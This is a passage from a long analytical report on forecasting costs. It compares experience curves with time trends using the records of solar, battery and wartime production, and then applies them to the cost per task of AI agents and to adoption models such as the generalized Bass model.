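An earlier test, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), produced a similar result with more rules. It compared six rules on 62 technologies, fitting cost levels instead of changes. The experience curve gave the best forecasts, with the time trend close behind. A rule based on each year's production, which represents economies of scale, was slightly worse at short horizons. A rule by the economist William Nordhaus that combines time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast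 so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining rules, so the choice of rule matters much less than how predictable the technology is.

However, a 2008 study by Alberth, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found the experience curve vastly superior to the time trend. Alberth used a different dataset and forecast costs one to six doublings of production ahead, rather than years ahead. Lafond and colleagues' own results are closer to those of Nagy and colleagues. Together, these two studies are stronger evidence than Alberth's, although their data overlap heavily.

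### Why the time trend does almost as well

If cumulative production grows by the same percentage every year, cost on an experience curve also falls by a constant percentage every year. For example, with a slope of −0.32 and growth of 40% a year, cost falls each year to 1.4^−0.32, or about 90%, of its previous level. A forecaster who ignored production and projected a fall of 10% a year would get the same answer. Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that it holds closely in real data, because production of most technologies grows roughly exponentially.

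For solar panels, for example, Lafond and colleagues estimated a slope of −0.380, and the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. Multiplying these gives a yearly change in ln(cost) of −0.121, the same as the change they measured directly. Their two forecasts of solar prices were nearly identical.

Irregular production helps tell the rules apart less than one might expect, because cumulative production smooths it out. If a factory that has made 1,000 units raises its yearly output by 50%, from 100 to 150, its cumulative production grows by 15% that year instead of 10%. More variation in production growth would make the experience curve easier to test and its slope easier to estimate.

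The two rules give different forecasts when growth changes for a long time. Suppose a task costs $10, the slope is −0.32, and growth in cumulative production drops from 40% a year to 10%. After five years, the time trend gives a cost of $5.84, but the experience curve gives $8.59. Growth could slow like this for agents when adoption and depth of use level off. If their use grew faster than before, the experience curve would give the lower cost.

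The growth of solar power will have to slow too. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Their median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour with a time trend, and $12 to $15 with an experience curve and plausible paths for production. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

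Nobody yet knows which rule works better after growth slows. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, chose the experience curve because it seems reasonable that more effort produces more progress. But they mention some evidence that technologies keep improving at the same pace after their markets are saturated, which would favour the time trend.

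### How large the errors should be

A simple formula gives the expected size of the error in a time trend, or in an experience curve when production grows steadily:

variance of the log error = K² × (t + t²/m)

Here t is the number of years ahead and K is the standard deviation of the yearly noise in ln(cost). In this formula, m is the number of yearly changes in the data, not the ceiling in the Bass model.

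Part of the error comes from future shocks. Each year adds a shock with variance K², and because the shocks are independent and don't fade, their total variance after t years is K²t. The rest comes from error in the estimated trend. The trend is estimated as the average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The same trend error is added every year, so after t years the total is t times as large and has variance K²t²/m.

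Suppose K is 0.15, about the value for solar panels, and the forecaster has five yearly changes and looks five years ahead. The bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10, and its square root is 3.16. Multiplying by 0.15 gives a log error of 0.47, or a factor of 1.6 either way. If the central forecast is $5, the cost should be between about $3.10 and $8.00 roughly two-thirds of the time. A 95% range extends by a factor of about 2.5 either way.

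The table gives the factor for other cases, all with a K of 0.15.

| Yearly changes in the data | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.61 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 1.17 | 1.45 | 1.79 |

More data improve a one-year forecast only a little, because most of its error comes from next year's random shock, but they improve a ten-year forecast a lot. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, errors kept shrinking as the number of yearly changes used for each forecast rose from 4 to 16.

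For short series, the formula understates the uncertainty because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With five changes, the variance doubles and the factor rises from 1.6 to 2.0. Shocks also tend to follow others in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond found that ignoring this made the predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Correcting for both problems gives a factor of roughly 2.4, although their approximation is not very accurate for so few data points.

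The range must be wider still if production is about to accelerate, because an error in the slope affects the forecast more when production grows faster. If past growth was steady and future growth is twice as fast, the t²/m part of the formula is four times as large. In the five-year example, this raises the bracket from 10 to 25 and the factor from 1.6 to 2.1, before any correction for the short series. These figures still assume that the forecaster knows future production, and errors in that forecast would widen the range further.

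Products that improve quickly are less predictable. Across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in ln(cost). For a product whose ln(cost) falls by 0.5 a year, as with transistors, K is 0.40, and the five-year error is a factor of 3.5 even without the corrections. The error range for solar panels is therefore too narrow for forecasting something that changes as fast as the prices of AI models.

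### The record for solar panels and batteries

In 1956, a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price of solar modules (the panels themselves) fell by about 10% a year on average from 1980, though it rose for a while in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive.

Nagy and colleagues based their solar forecast on data that ended in 2009, soon after that rise. They used a time trend and predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. *Slowing Climate Change and Ocean Acidification by Converting Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (2025) cites a cost of 4.8 cents for solar electricity in 2021. Baumgärtner and Farmer's average for 2022, which counts every country equally, is 9.7 cents. Both figures fall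 within the range, but this is only a rough check because neither is specific to home systems, which cost about one and a half times as much as industrial ones.

The models that governments used for climate policy did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, they fell by about 80%, compared with 23% under the average projection.

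Extrapolating the old trend would have been much better but still not very accurate. If costs had kept falling 10% a year, the 2020 cost would have been 35% of its 2010 level. It was actually about 20%, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of 1.8. The forecaster should have expected an error of about that size, since the error formula gives a factor of 1.7 for a ten-year forecast from 30 yearly changes with a K of 0.15.

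Batteries have a similar record, with costs falling by roughly 10% a year for several decades, according to Way and colleagues. *Slowing Climate Change and Ocean Acidification* cites a 2021 study by Ziegler and Trancik, which found that the cost of lithium batteries had fallen 97% since 1991. That is an average fall of 11% a year over 30 years.

Way and colleagues also ran hindcasts with an experience curve for solar power, wind power and batteries, starting at regular intervals in the past. Most of the later costs fell within the 95% ranges. The forecasts for electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, were less accurate because the data series were short and noisy, but the ranges were wide enough to allow for this. All these hindcasts used the amounts of equipment actually installed, so they tested only the cost rule and not forecasts of production.

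The solar trend continues in the most recent data. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of modules and the cost of everything else in a solar installation, such as mounting and permits, have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. For onshore wind, turbines became about 4% cheaper a year, but the other installation costs didn't fall, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install.

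A single learning rate can be misleading when a product has parts like these. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $50 falls by 10% a year and $50 stays constant. The total falls by 5% in the first year. After ten years, the falling part costs about $17 and the total falls by only 2.6% a year, even though each part's rate of change is the same as before. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the decline in wind power's cost to slow in this way, with the cost approaching a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. An agent's cost may also have parts that change at different rates, such as computing and human review.

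Assuming a cost floor without evidence for it is risky. Way and colleagues show that many climate models set a minimum cost for solar systems and that real costs repeatedly fell below it. The wind forecast has a better basis, because Baumgärtner and Farmer measured a part of the cost that had not fallen in almost three decades. That part could still start falling if someone found an easier way to install turbines.

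### Costs that rose or stayed the same

Nuclear power is the best-known failure of the experience curve. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three after the first commercial plants opened. For several decades, experts forecast costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three. A workshop summary from the National Academies calls such cases "negative learning" and gives the Lockheed Tristar airliner and French reactors as other examples. For such cases, the slope in the equation is positive. A slope of 0.1 means cost rises by 7% with each doubling.

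Other costs hardly change. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, because producers have had to dig up less accessible deposits as their methods improved. Way and colleagues report that the cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide hasn't fallen in 50 years of commercial use. They believe that the vast majority of technologies have roughly constant costs and that products like solar panels are among the few exceptions.

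The results of the big tests look better than a forecaster should expect because of how the technologies were chosen. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear power, that showed no statistically significant improvement. Lafond and colleagues took their 51 products from the remaining 53. The selection used each product's full history, which a forecaster with six years of data wouldn't have had. The tests therefore show how well a trend continues in products that turned out to improve, but not how often a promising early trend disappears.

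It is hard to know in advance which group a new product belongs to. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that standardization helps, as with solar panels, which are small, similar and easy to install. Copies of a software agent are identical, which is encouraging, but connecting one to a particular company's systems may be less standardized, more like installing a wind turbine.

Changes in quality can also hide progress. Farmer and Lafond's data on television sets don't adjust for how much better the sets became, so the price of a set understates the improvement. A forecaster who tracks the price of an agent subscription while the agent becomes more capable would also underestimate progress.

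### Whether production lowers cost or lower cost raises production

An experience curve can fit perfectly even if production has no effect on cost. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year because of advances in other industries, and every 1% cut in price raises sales by 2%. Sales then grow by about 20% a year, and eventually so does cumulative production. Dividing −0.10 by 0.20 gives a slope of −0.5, or a learning rate of 29%. A government that used this curve would expect costs to fall by 29% if it doubled cumulative production through subsidies, but the subsidies would have no effect on cost.

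Economists call this reverse causation. It is hard to rule out with ordinary data, because cumulative production usually grows so steadily over time that a regression can't separate its effect from the effect of time. Other causes of falling costs can also grow over the same period. In Japan, according to the National Academies, solar costs fell rapidly only after significant funding went into applied research.

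The Second World War offered a way to separate these effects. The American military ordered what it needed for the battlefield, so falling prices were not the main reason production grew. Production also rose and then fell, which broke its usual link with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity in making ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with unit costs for more than 500 military products and price indices for ten categories of contracts.

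One of their examples is an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car fell more or less continuously. This is evidence that the savings didn't come only from a high rate of production. It doesn't show whether experience or time was responsible, since both kept increasing.

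*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) and its earlier version both attribute the fall in costs across all the data about equally to experience and to a time trend independent of it. This split is an average, and costs fell sharply with experience for some products and much less for others. Mishina's study of the B-17 found that productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down, although this pattern didn't hold across the wider data. Wartime factories are also very different from software, so an equal split is only a starting point for agents.

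If production keeps growing as it has, a forecast changes little whether time or experience causes the fall in cost, and a time trend is simpler and almost as accurate. The cause matters if production is about to change for a reason other than its own cost, such as a chip shortage, a new subsidy or a saturated market. In the earlier example, growth in cumulative production dropped from 40% to 10% a year. A $10 task would then cost $5.84 after five years if only time mattered, $8.59 if only experience mattered, and $7.08 if each accounted for half of the fall. The forecaster has to take this split from outside evidence, because the failure of Nordhaus's rule suggests that a product's own history can't determine it. A reasonable approach is to use the equal split for the central forecast and the other two figures to show how much the forecast depends on the split.

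This split matters for policy even when it doesn't affect a forecast. If the split is equal, an estimated slope of −0.32 means a true effect of only about −0.16. A programme that doubled cumulative production would then cut costs by about 10%, half the reduction that the experience curve seems to imply.

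## Building a cost curve for the work agents do

An experience curve needs a unit of cost that means the same thing every year, and for agents the price of a token does not. In November 2026, small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Ember) all had list prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of ordinary length. But at high effort settings, a test task cost $0.10 with Luna, $0.14 with Ember and $0.25 with Haiku. Willison (2026) takes these figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis and argues that comparing prices per token no longer makes sense, because models use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem. Cost per task isn't a perfect unit either, since Luna also scored about a third lower than the other two.

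### Which cost to forecast

Token prices are the easiest data to find because vendors publish them. But each model has several prices, and they can change by different amounts. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, it cut the input and output prices by 20%, to $8 and $40 per million tokens. It cut the price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed, by 60%, from $1 to $0.40. Agents constantly reread their earlier work, so the cached-input price has a large effect on the cost of running them. The cost of a run with 10 million cached tokens, 0.5 million new input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens would have fallen 36%, from $25 to $16.

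The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score is a better unit, because it includes the number of tokens and holds quality roughly constant. The cost per completed task also includes failed attempts. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) calculates it as the token cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is expected to need 1/0.8, or 1.25, attempts. This estimate is slightly too low, because a task the agent has already failed is probably harder than average.

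The total cost also includes people's time. Suppose an agent processes insurance claims, and each attempt uses $2 worth of tokens. A clerk who costs $60 an hour spends six minutes checking each attempt, which adds $6. The agent succeeds 80% of the time, and the firm reruns failed attempts. Connecting the agent to the firm's systems costs $12,000, or $1 per claim over 12,000 claims.

cost per accepted claim = (tokens + checking) / success rate + integration = (2 + 6)/0.8 + 1 = $11

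Tokens account for $2.50 of this, or 23%. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) quotes a similar estimate from McKinsey, that tokens make up 20–25% of the variable cost of running AI. If token prices fell tenfold, the cost per claim would fall by only 20%, to $8.75.

A cheaper model can raise the total cost. Bellio (2026), in *The Price of AI Is Not the Cost of AI*, points out that the savings disappear if the model needs extra corrections. In Bellio's example, a model that uses $0.40 of tokens per attempt but succeeds 60% of the time would cost $11.67 per accepted claim.

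A fully autonomous agent works without the clerk, so each claim costs $3 plus the damage from the one in five that goes wrong. If a mistake costs $20, that adds $4 per claim on average, and if it costs $200, it adds $40. Token prices therefore matter most for unsupervised work where mistakes are cheap. Ramp Economics Lab reported in November 2026 that people still direct and supervise most of the AI use that businesses pay for, so for now a forecast should include the cost of checking.

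### How fast the price of a given performance falls

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) made one of the most careful estimates of this rate in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025, then estimated how fast the price of achieving a given score fell. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since these are the ones a cost-conscious buyer would choose.

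| Benchmark | Yearly price reduction, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly price reduction, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (knowledge and reasoning) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the decline in price as five- to tenfold a year. But software engineering is the closest of the three to agents' work, and its estimate comes from only 13 observations. Its interval includes factors below 1, which would mean that the price rose. The rate also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

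Prices fell much faster on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks. From mid-2023 to mid-2025, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, or fell by a factor of about 64 a year. Other reasonable fits to the same data give factors from about 33 to 146. Timing may explain part of the faster decline, since Gundlach and colleagues suspect that prices fell unusually fast before their data begin.

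The research group Epoch AI also estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year, but calls this very rough. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini. In December, the same score took about 5 million with GPT-5.2. The newer model charged more per token, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on them.

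Estimates of how fast prices fall are much lower when they don't hold performance fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that list prices per token halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, a decline of less than twofold a year. Flagship prices followed no clear exponential trend. These rates understate how fast the price of a given level of performance fell, because a cheap model in 2026 is far better than one in 2023. Du also sorts the models into tiers by price, so a model that gets much cheaper can move to a lower tier instead of reducing the average price in its original tier.

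Gartner (2026) forecasts that running a model with one trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% fall would average 37% a year, or a factor of 1.6 each year. The faster estimates are consistent with this forecast because Gartner holds the size of the model fixed. If a smaller model can do the same job, the cost of the job falls even if the cost of running the large model doesn't.

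Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. This measures the fall in the computing needed to train a model to a given level, but customers don't pay for training by the task. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress alone lowers usage prices about threefold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. A forecaster should therefore start with a rate of five- to tenfold a year for fixed performance, but allow for much slower progress on agents' work.

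### Why the bill can rise while prices fall

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding tasks done by agents used 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat. Gartner's figure is 5 to 30 times as many per task. If a task uses 30 times the tokens at a tenth of the price per token, it costs three times as much. This comparison makes agents look a little too expensive, because one agent run can replace many chats and the work a person would do between them.

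Token use also depends on more than the model. Nexithon Technologies reports a test of six models in which changing only the software that coordinates them cut the cost per task by 41%. Token use can also vary when the same agent repeats the same problem. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that the most expensive runs generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured a spread of only 1.34 but cites a case where two identical runs differed by a factor of 30. A cost series for agents needs repeated runs of each task, or this noise may look like a trend.

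Buyers also pay more when they move to better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. In autumn 2026, running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $13,129 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $2,407 with Gemini 4 Argon.

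Not all buyers move up, however. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the share of tokens that went to frontier models fell from a peak of 53% in August 2026 to 45% in September. The average price businesses paid per million tokens was $0.68, down 41% from its March peak of $1.15. Businesses would have to use 69% more tokens for their spending to stay the same. Among the 1% of firms that spend most on AI, monthly spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, to $7,205, although Ramp notes that the group is small and many engineers take holidays that month.

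That price decline includes customers switching to cheaper models, so it isn't a measure of technical progress. Its size also depends on the starting point. Ramp elsewhere gives an average of $0.72 for April, which would leave hardly any decline between April and September. The April figure may come from a different method, but a forecaster should in any case avoid measuring a trend from a peak.

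### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

Agents now attempt tasks that would take a person hours. Longer tasks should cost more in total, but it is less clear whether they also cost more per hour of work. Ord investigated this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with its budget. He calculated an hourly cost by dividing the budget by the time horizon, which is measured in the hours a person would need. At their cheapest points, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Near the limit of their abilities, they cost much more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

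Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, agents would be able to do a task well before it made financial sense to use them for it. He notes that the chart covers few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on an older model.

A more serious problem is that the method overstates the cost of ordinary tasks. It divides the budget by the time horizon, but the budget is the most an agent may spend on any task, and the agent usually spends less. A bigger budget raises the horizon partly by letting the agent finish some very long tasks, so the method prices an ordinary task as if it were one of those. In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, whereas reaching a horizon in that range on Ord's method takes a budget of more than $10.

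In the same records, successful runs near each model's horizon cost around 3% of what a person would, and this share was no higher for newer models. The 3% is probably too low, because the runs that succeed tend to be the cheap ones. But this bias would have to grow with each new model to hide a rising trend. The individual runs are better evidence than the chart, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the hourly cost rises with the length of the task.

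Even if Ord is right about new models, the high cost may not last long. Epoch AI points out that all the models he compared were state of the art when they came out. If an agent's work first costs ten times as much as a person's and then gets five to ten times cheaper each year, the costs will be equal after 12 to 17 months.

### List prices are not costs

A vendor can change its price even when its costs stay the same. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until the end of November 2026, with both prices set to double on December 1. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% after launch, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). OpenAI may have found cheaper ways to run the model, but competition is at least as likely an explanation. PitchBook notes that a price cut can come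 from better economics or from a subsidy.

OpenAI's flagship prices fell between 2023 and 2025, but whether they rose or fell in 2026 depends on which model the forecaster counts as the successor. Everpure lists GPT-4 at $30 for input and $60 for output in March 2023, and GPT-5 at $1.25 and $10 in August 2025. Counting three input tokens for every output token, the average price fell from $37.50 to $3.44. By the same formula, GPT-5.6 Sol launched at $11.25 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Sol at $4.00 in September, according to AIMultiple. OpenAI also sold a more powerful model that autumn, GPT-6 Astra, which cost $20.

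*The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had subsidized its flagship before the price rose again. If so, anyone fitting a curve to the earlier years would mistake the subsidy for progress. A similar error can occur when competition reduces high margins. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the high prices of reasoning models reflected market power, since no firm could have profitably charged $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. That conclusion assumes that DeepSeek made a profit at that price and that the two models were comparable.

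Gundlach and colleagues try to remove the effect of profit margins by looking separately at models that anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer these models, so competition should keep prices close to costs. Prices for downloadable models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold in mathematics, compared with 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold for all models. Forecasters can use market prices to predict what buyers will pay, but they should use the prices of downloadable models to estimate how long the decline can last.

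### Choosing a measure of experience

The best measure of experience for a cost-per-task curve would be the number of tasks agents have finished. No public count exists, and companies would have to agree on what a task is before they could combine their counts.

Token counts grow more slowly as models become more efficient. In the FrontierMath example, the newer model reached the same score with about an eighth of the tokens. A switch from chatbots to agents would raise the count, and could multiply it, even if the number of finished jobs stayed the same.

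Chips have the best public data. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an open database of AI chip sales, with estimates of the chips' total computing power. But laboratories also use chips for training, and owners may leave some idle. Better hardware explains only part of the fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which accounts for about a fifth of the price decline on GPQA-Diamond, measured in logarithms. Chips are therefore a reasonable measure of experience for the hardware part of the cost but not for the rest.

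Gundlach and colleagues have published their data and code, and Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running its tests on each model. A forecaster can extend these series by recording every few months which model reaches a fixed score at the lowest cost. Data on the costs of checking and integration are much harder to find, and firms will usually have to measure those costs themselves.

### A learning rate that proves very little

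If the cumulative number of tasks done by agents grows tenfold a year and the price of a task falls tenfold a year, an experience curve fits perfectly, with a slope of ln(0.1)/ln(10), or −1. Each doubling of experience halves the price, so the learning rate is 50%. That is higher than the 23% for solar panels and slightly higher than the 44% for transistors.

A time trend in which the price falls by 90% a year fits the data as well as the experience curve does, because the two are equivalent when use grows at a steady rate. The data also can't rule out that lower prices caused the growth in use, rather than the reverse.

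The learning rate also depends heavily on the growth in use, which nobody outside the laboratories can measure well.

| Yearly growth in cumulative tasks | Learning rate if price falls fivefold a year | Learning rate if price falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 55% | 68% |
| Tenfold | 38% | 50% |
| Fortyfold | 26% | 35% |

Only a change in how fast use grows could separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Suppose a task costs $1 after several years in which use grew tenfold annually, and the number of tasks done then only doubles each year. Cumulative tasks grow 2.8-fold in the first year, because more tasks are done that year than in all previous years combined. The experience curve predicts a price of $0.36 after one year and $0.16 after two, while the time trend predicts $0.10 and $0.01.

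These predictions are far apart, but prices that fall so quickly also fluctuate a lot. If Farmer and Lafond's relationship between speed and noise extends to such rapid declines, a typical yearly shock would move prices by a factor of about six. The two predictions differ by a factor of only 3.6 after the first year, so it could take several years of slower growth to tell which rule is right. This is only a rough guide, because their relationship comes from technologies that mostly improved much more slowly.

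### Which of the solar and battery conditions hold

Price records for solar panels and batteries use units that don't change, such as the watt of solar capacity, but a "coding task" can mean a ten-line function or a week's project. A fixed benchmark provides a constant unit only until models become too good for it to measure their progress, which Ho and colleagues note happens to most benchmarks within years or even months. They use a statistical model to place many benchmarks on one scale, which could make a longer series possible, but a level on that scale doesn't correspond to a specific job that a firm wants done.

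Charging for finished work would give forecasters a more useful unit. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that she would like enterprise customers to pay only for completed work, according to Roytburg. If vendors did this for standard jobs such as resolving a customer complaint, forecasters could track the price of each job directly. They would still need to check that the standard for completion stayed the same.

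The series for agents is also much too short. Gundlach and colleagues' data cover about a year and a half, compared with decades for solar panels and batteries. Even Farmer and Lafond's correction for short series needs at least four yearly changes. Monthly prices give more data points, but they don't show whether the trend would continue through a recession, a chip shortage or the end of a price war.

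Production is probably a weaker source of learning for AI than it was for solar panels. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for about 70% of the price decline on GPQA-Diamond, again measured in logarithms. Researchers could find many of these improvements without agents completing more tasks for customers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that algorithmic gains in training depend largely on the scale of training and may need ever more computing power to continue. This suggests that cumulative training may be a better measure of experience than cumulative tasks.

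Use still helps indirectly, since customers' payments fund research and larger training runs, so it is hard to say how much progress would slow if adoption stalled. For agents, a time trend is a better central forecast than the equal split between time and experience from wartime production. An experience curve is an alternative in case the growth in use changes.

### Projecting each part of the cost separately

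As with wind power, the parts of an agent's cost can change at different rates. In the insurance example, the $11 cost per accepted claim consists of $2.50 for tokens, $7.50 for checking and $1 for integration. The table projects this cost three years ahead, with the success rate and integration cost unchanged.

| Token cost per claim | Total if checking cost falls 20% a year | Total if checking cost falls 50% a year |
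|---|---|---|
| Falls tenfold a year | $4.84 | $1.94 |
| Falls fivefold a year | $4.86 | $1.96 |
| Stays the same | $7.34 | $4.44 |
| Rises threefold a year | $72.34 | $69.44 |

The result changes by only two cents if token costs fall tenfold a year instead of fivefold, because tokens soon cost almost nothing either way. How fast checking gets cheaper matters far more. A forecaster with a week to improve this forecast would do better to time the clerks who check the claims than to research token prices, even though token prices are much easier to find.

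The last row shows what would happen if the firm always used the best model and the cost of doing so kept rising at the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range. A sensible firm wouldn't pay $72 for a claim that a cheaper model could handle, but it might pay that much for a complicated claim that no agent could handle before. The forecaster should therefore make separate cost curves for work that agents already do and work they are just becoming able to do, instead of averaging them.

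## Joining cost to adoption and adding up the errors

In the insurance example, the cost per claim could fall from $11 to $4.84 in three years. Turning that into an adoption forecast requires an assumption about how firms respond to lower costs. Firms may adopt sooner, adopt when they otherwise never would have, or hand more work to agents they already use. Each response needs a different link between the cost and adoption models, and every link passes on the errors in its inputs.

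### Lower prices and faster adoption

The generalized Bass model, which Bass, Krishnan and Jain published in 1994, lets price change the speed of adoption. Langrené and colleagues give its equation:

(dF/dt) / (1 − F) = (p + qF) × x(t)

The left side is the rate at which the remaining firms adopt, and x(t) depends on the percentage change in price and other influences. In a common form, x is 1 plus a constant times the yearly fall in price. If the constant is 1.5 and the price falls 20% a year, x is 1.3. In the example with 600 potential adopters, 100 of which have adopted, the other 500 then adopt at 12.1% a year instead of 9.3%, which gives 61 new adopters a year instead of 47.

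If the price keeps falling 20% a year, x stays at 1.3, and the result is an ordinary Bass curve with p and q both 1.3 times as high. New adoption peaks after 4.8 years instead of 6.2. The plain Bass model can therefore fit products whose prices fell steadily, even though it leaves price out. But p and q borrowed from such products already include the effect of their falling prices, so a forecaster who then adds the full price effect for agents counts part of it twice.

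Price does seem to matter for consumer products. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, a study of 31 household durables, found that whether a product was expensive had a sizable effect on how fast it spread. But the price of agents' work can fall much faster than the prices of durables, and the faster it falls, the more the formula's result depends on how the fall is measured. For a 20% fall, x is 1.30 with the yearly percentage and 1.33 with the equivalent continuous rate. For a 90% fall, x is 2.35 with the first and 4.45 with the second.

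The formula also responds only to changes in price. If the price falls by 90% and then stays there, x returns to 1 and the ceiling is the same as before, even though many more firms can now afford agents.

### A cost threshold for each firm

In a threshold model, a firm adopts an agent once it costs less than the firm's present way of doing the work. Suppose the median insurer spends $8 to process a claim without an agent, and about two-thirds of insurers spend between $4 and $16. If these costs follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the share of firms that would save money with an agent is easy to calculate. The table uses the present cost and two of the projected costs from the insurance example.

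| Cost per claim with an agent | Share of firms that would save money | Rise in that share if the cost falls another 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $11.00 (now) | 32% | 1.6% |
| $4.84 (checking gets 20% cheaper a year) | 76% | 0.6% |
| $1.94 (checking gets 50% cheaper a year) | 98% | 0.1% |

If costs fall at a steady rate, this share follows an S-curve even if no firm imitates another. So a forecaster can't tell from an S-shaped history whether adoption will continue when prices stop falling. It would continue if firms imitate each other, but stop if they adopt only when the cost falls below a threshold.

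Real firms don't switch as soon as an agent becomes cheaper, because they have contracts, staff and old software, and many won't have calculated their present cost. A practical compromise is to use the threshold share as a ceiling that moves with cost, and a Bass curve to model how quickly firms approach it. The $8 in this example is invented, but firms can measure their own figure, so this ceiling is easier to check than one fitted to early adoption data.

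### When adoption also lowers cost

If agents get cheaper as they do more work, cost and adoption affect each other. Bass connected them in *The Relationship between Diffusion Rates, Experience Curves, and Demand Elasticities* (1980). Demand elasticity is how many percent demand rises when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose an advertising campaign raises the amount of work agents do by 10%, the slope of the experience curve is −0.32 and the elasticity is 2. For simplicity, assume cumulative work also rises by 10%. Cost then falls by about 3.2%, which raises demand by 6.4%. The extra work lowers cost again, which adds another 4.1%, then 2.6%, and so on. The total increase in work is 10%/(1 − 0.32 × 2), or about 28%.

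In the simplest version of such a model, the price is proportional to cost, and sales equal the rate of new adoption on a Bass curve times a power of the price. Writing b for the size of the slope and η for the elasticity, the solution is:

cumulative production ∝ F^(1/(1 − bη))

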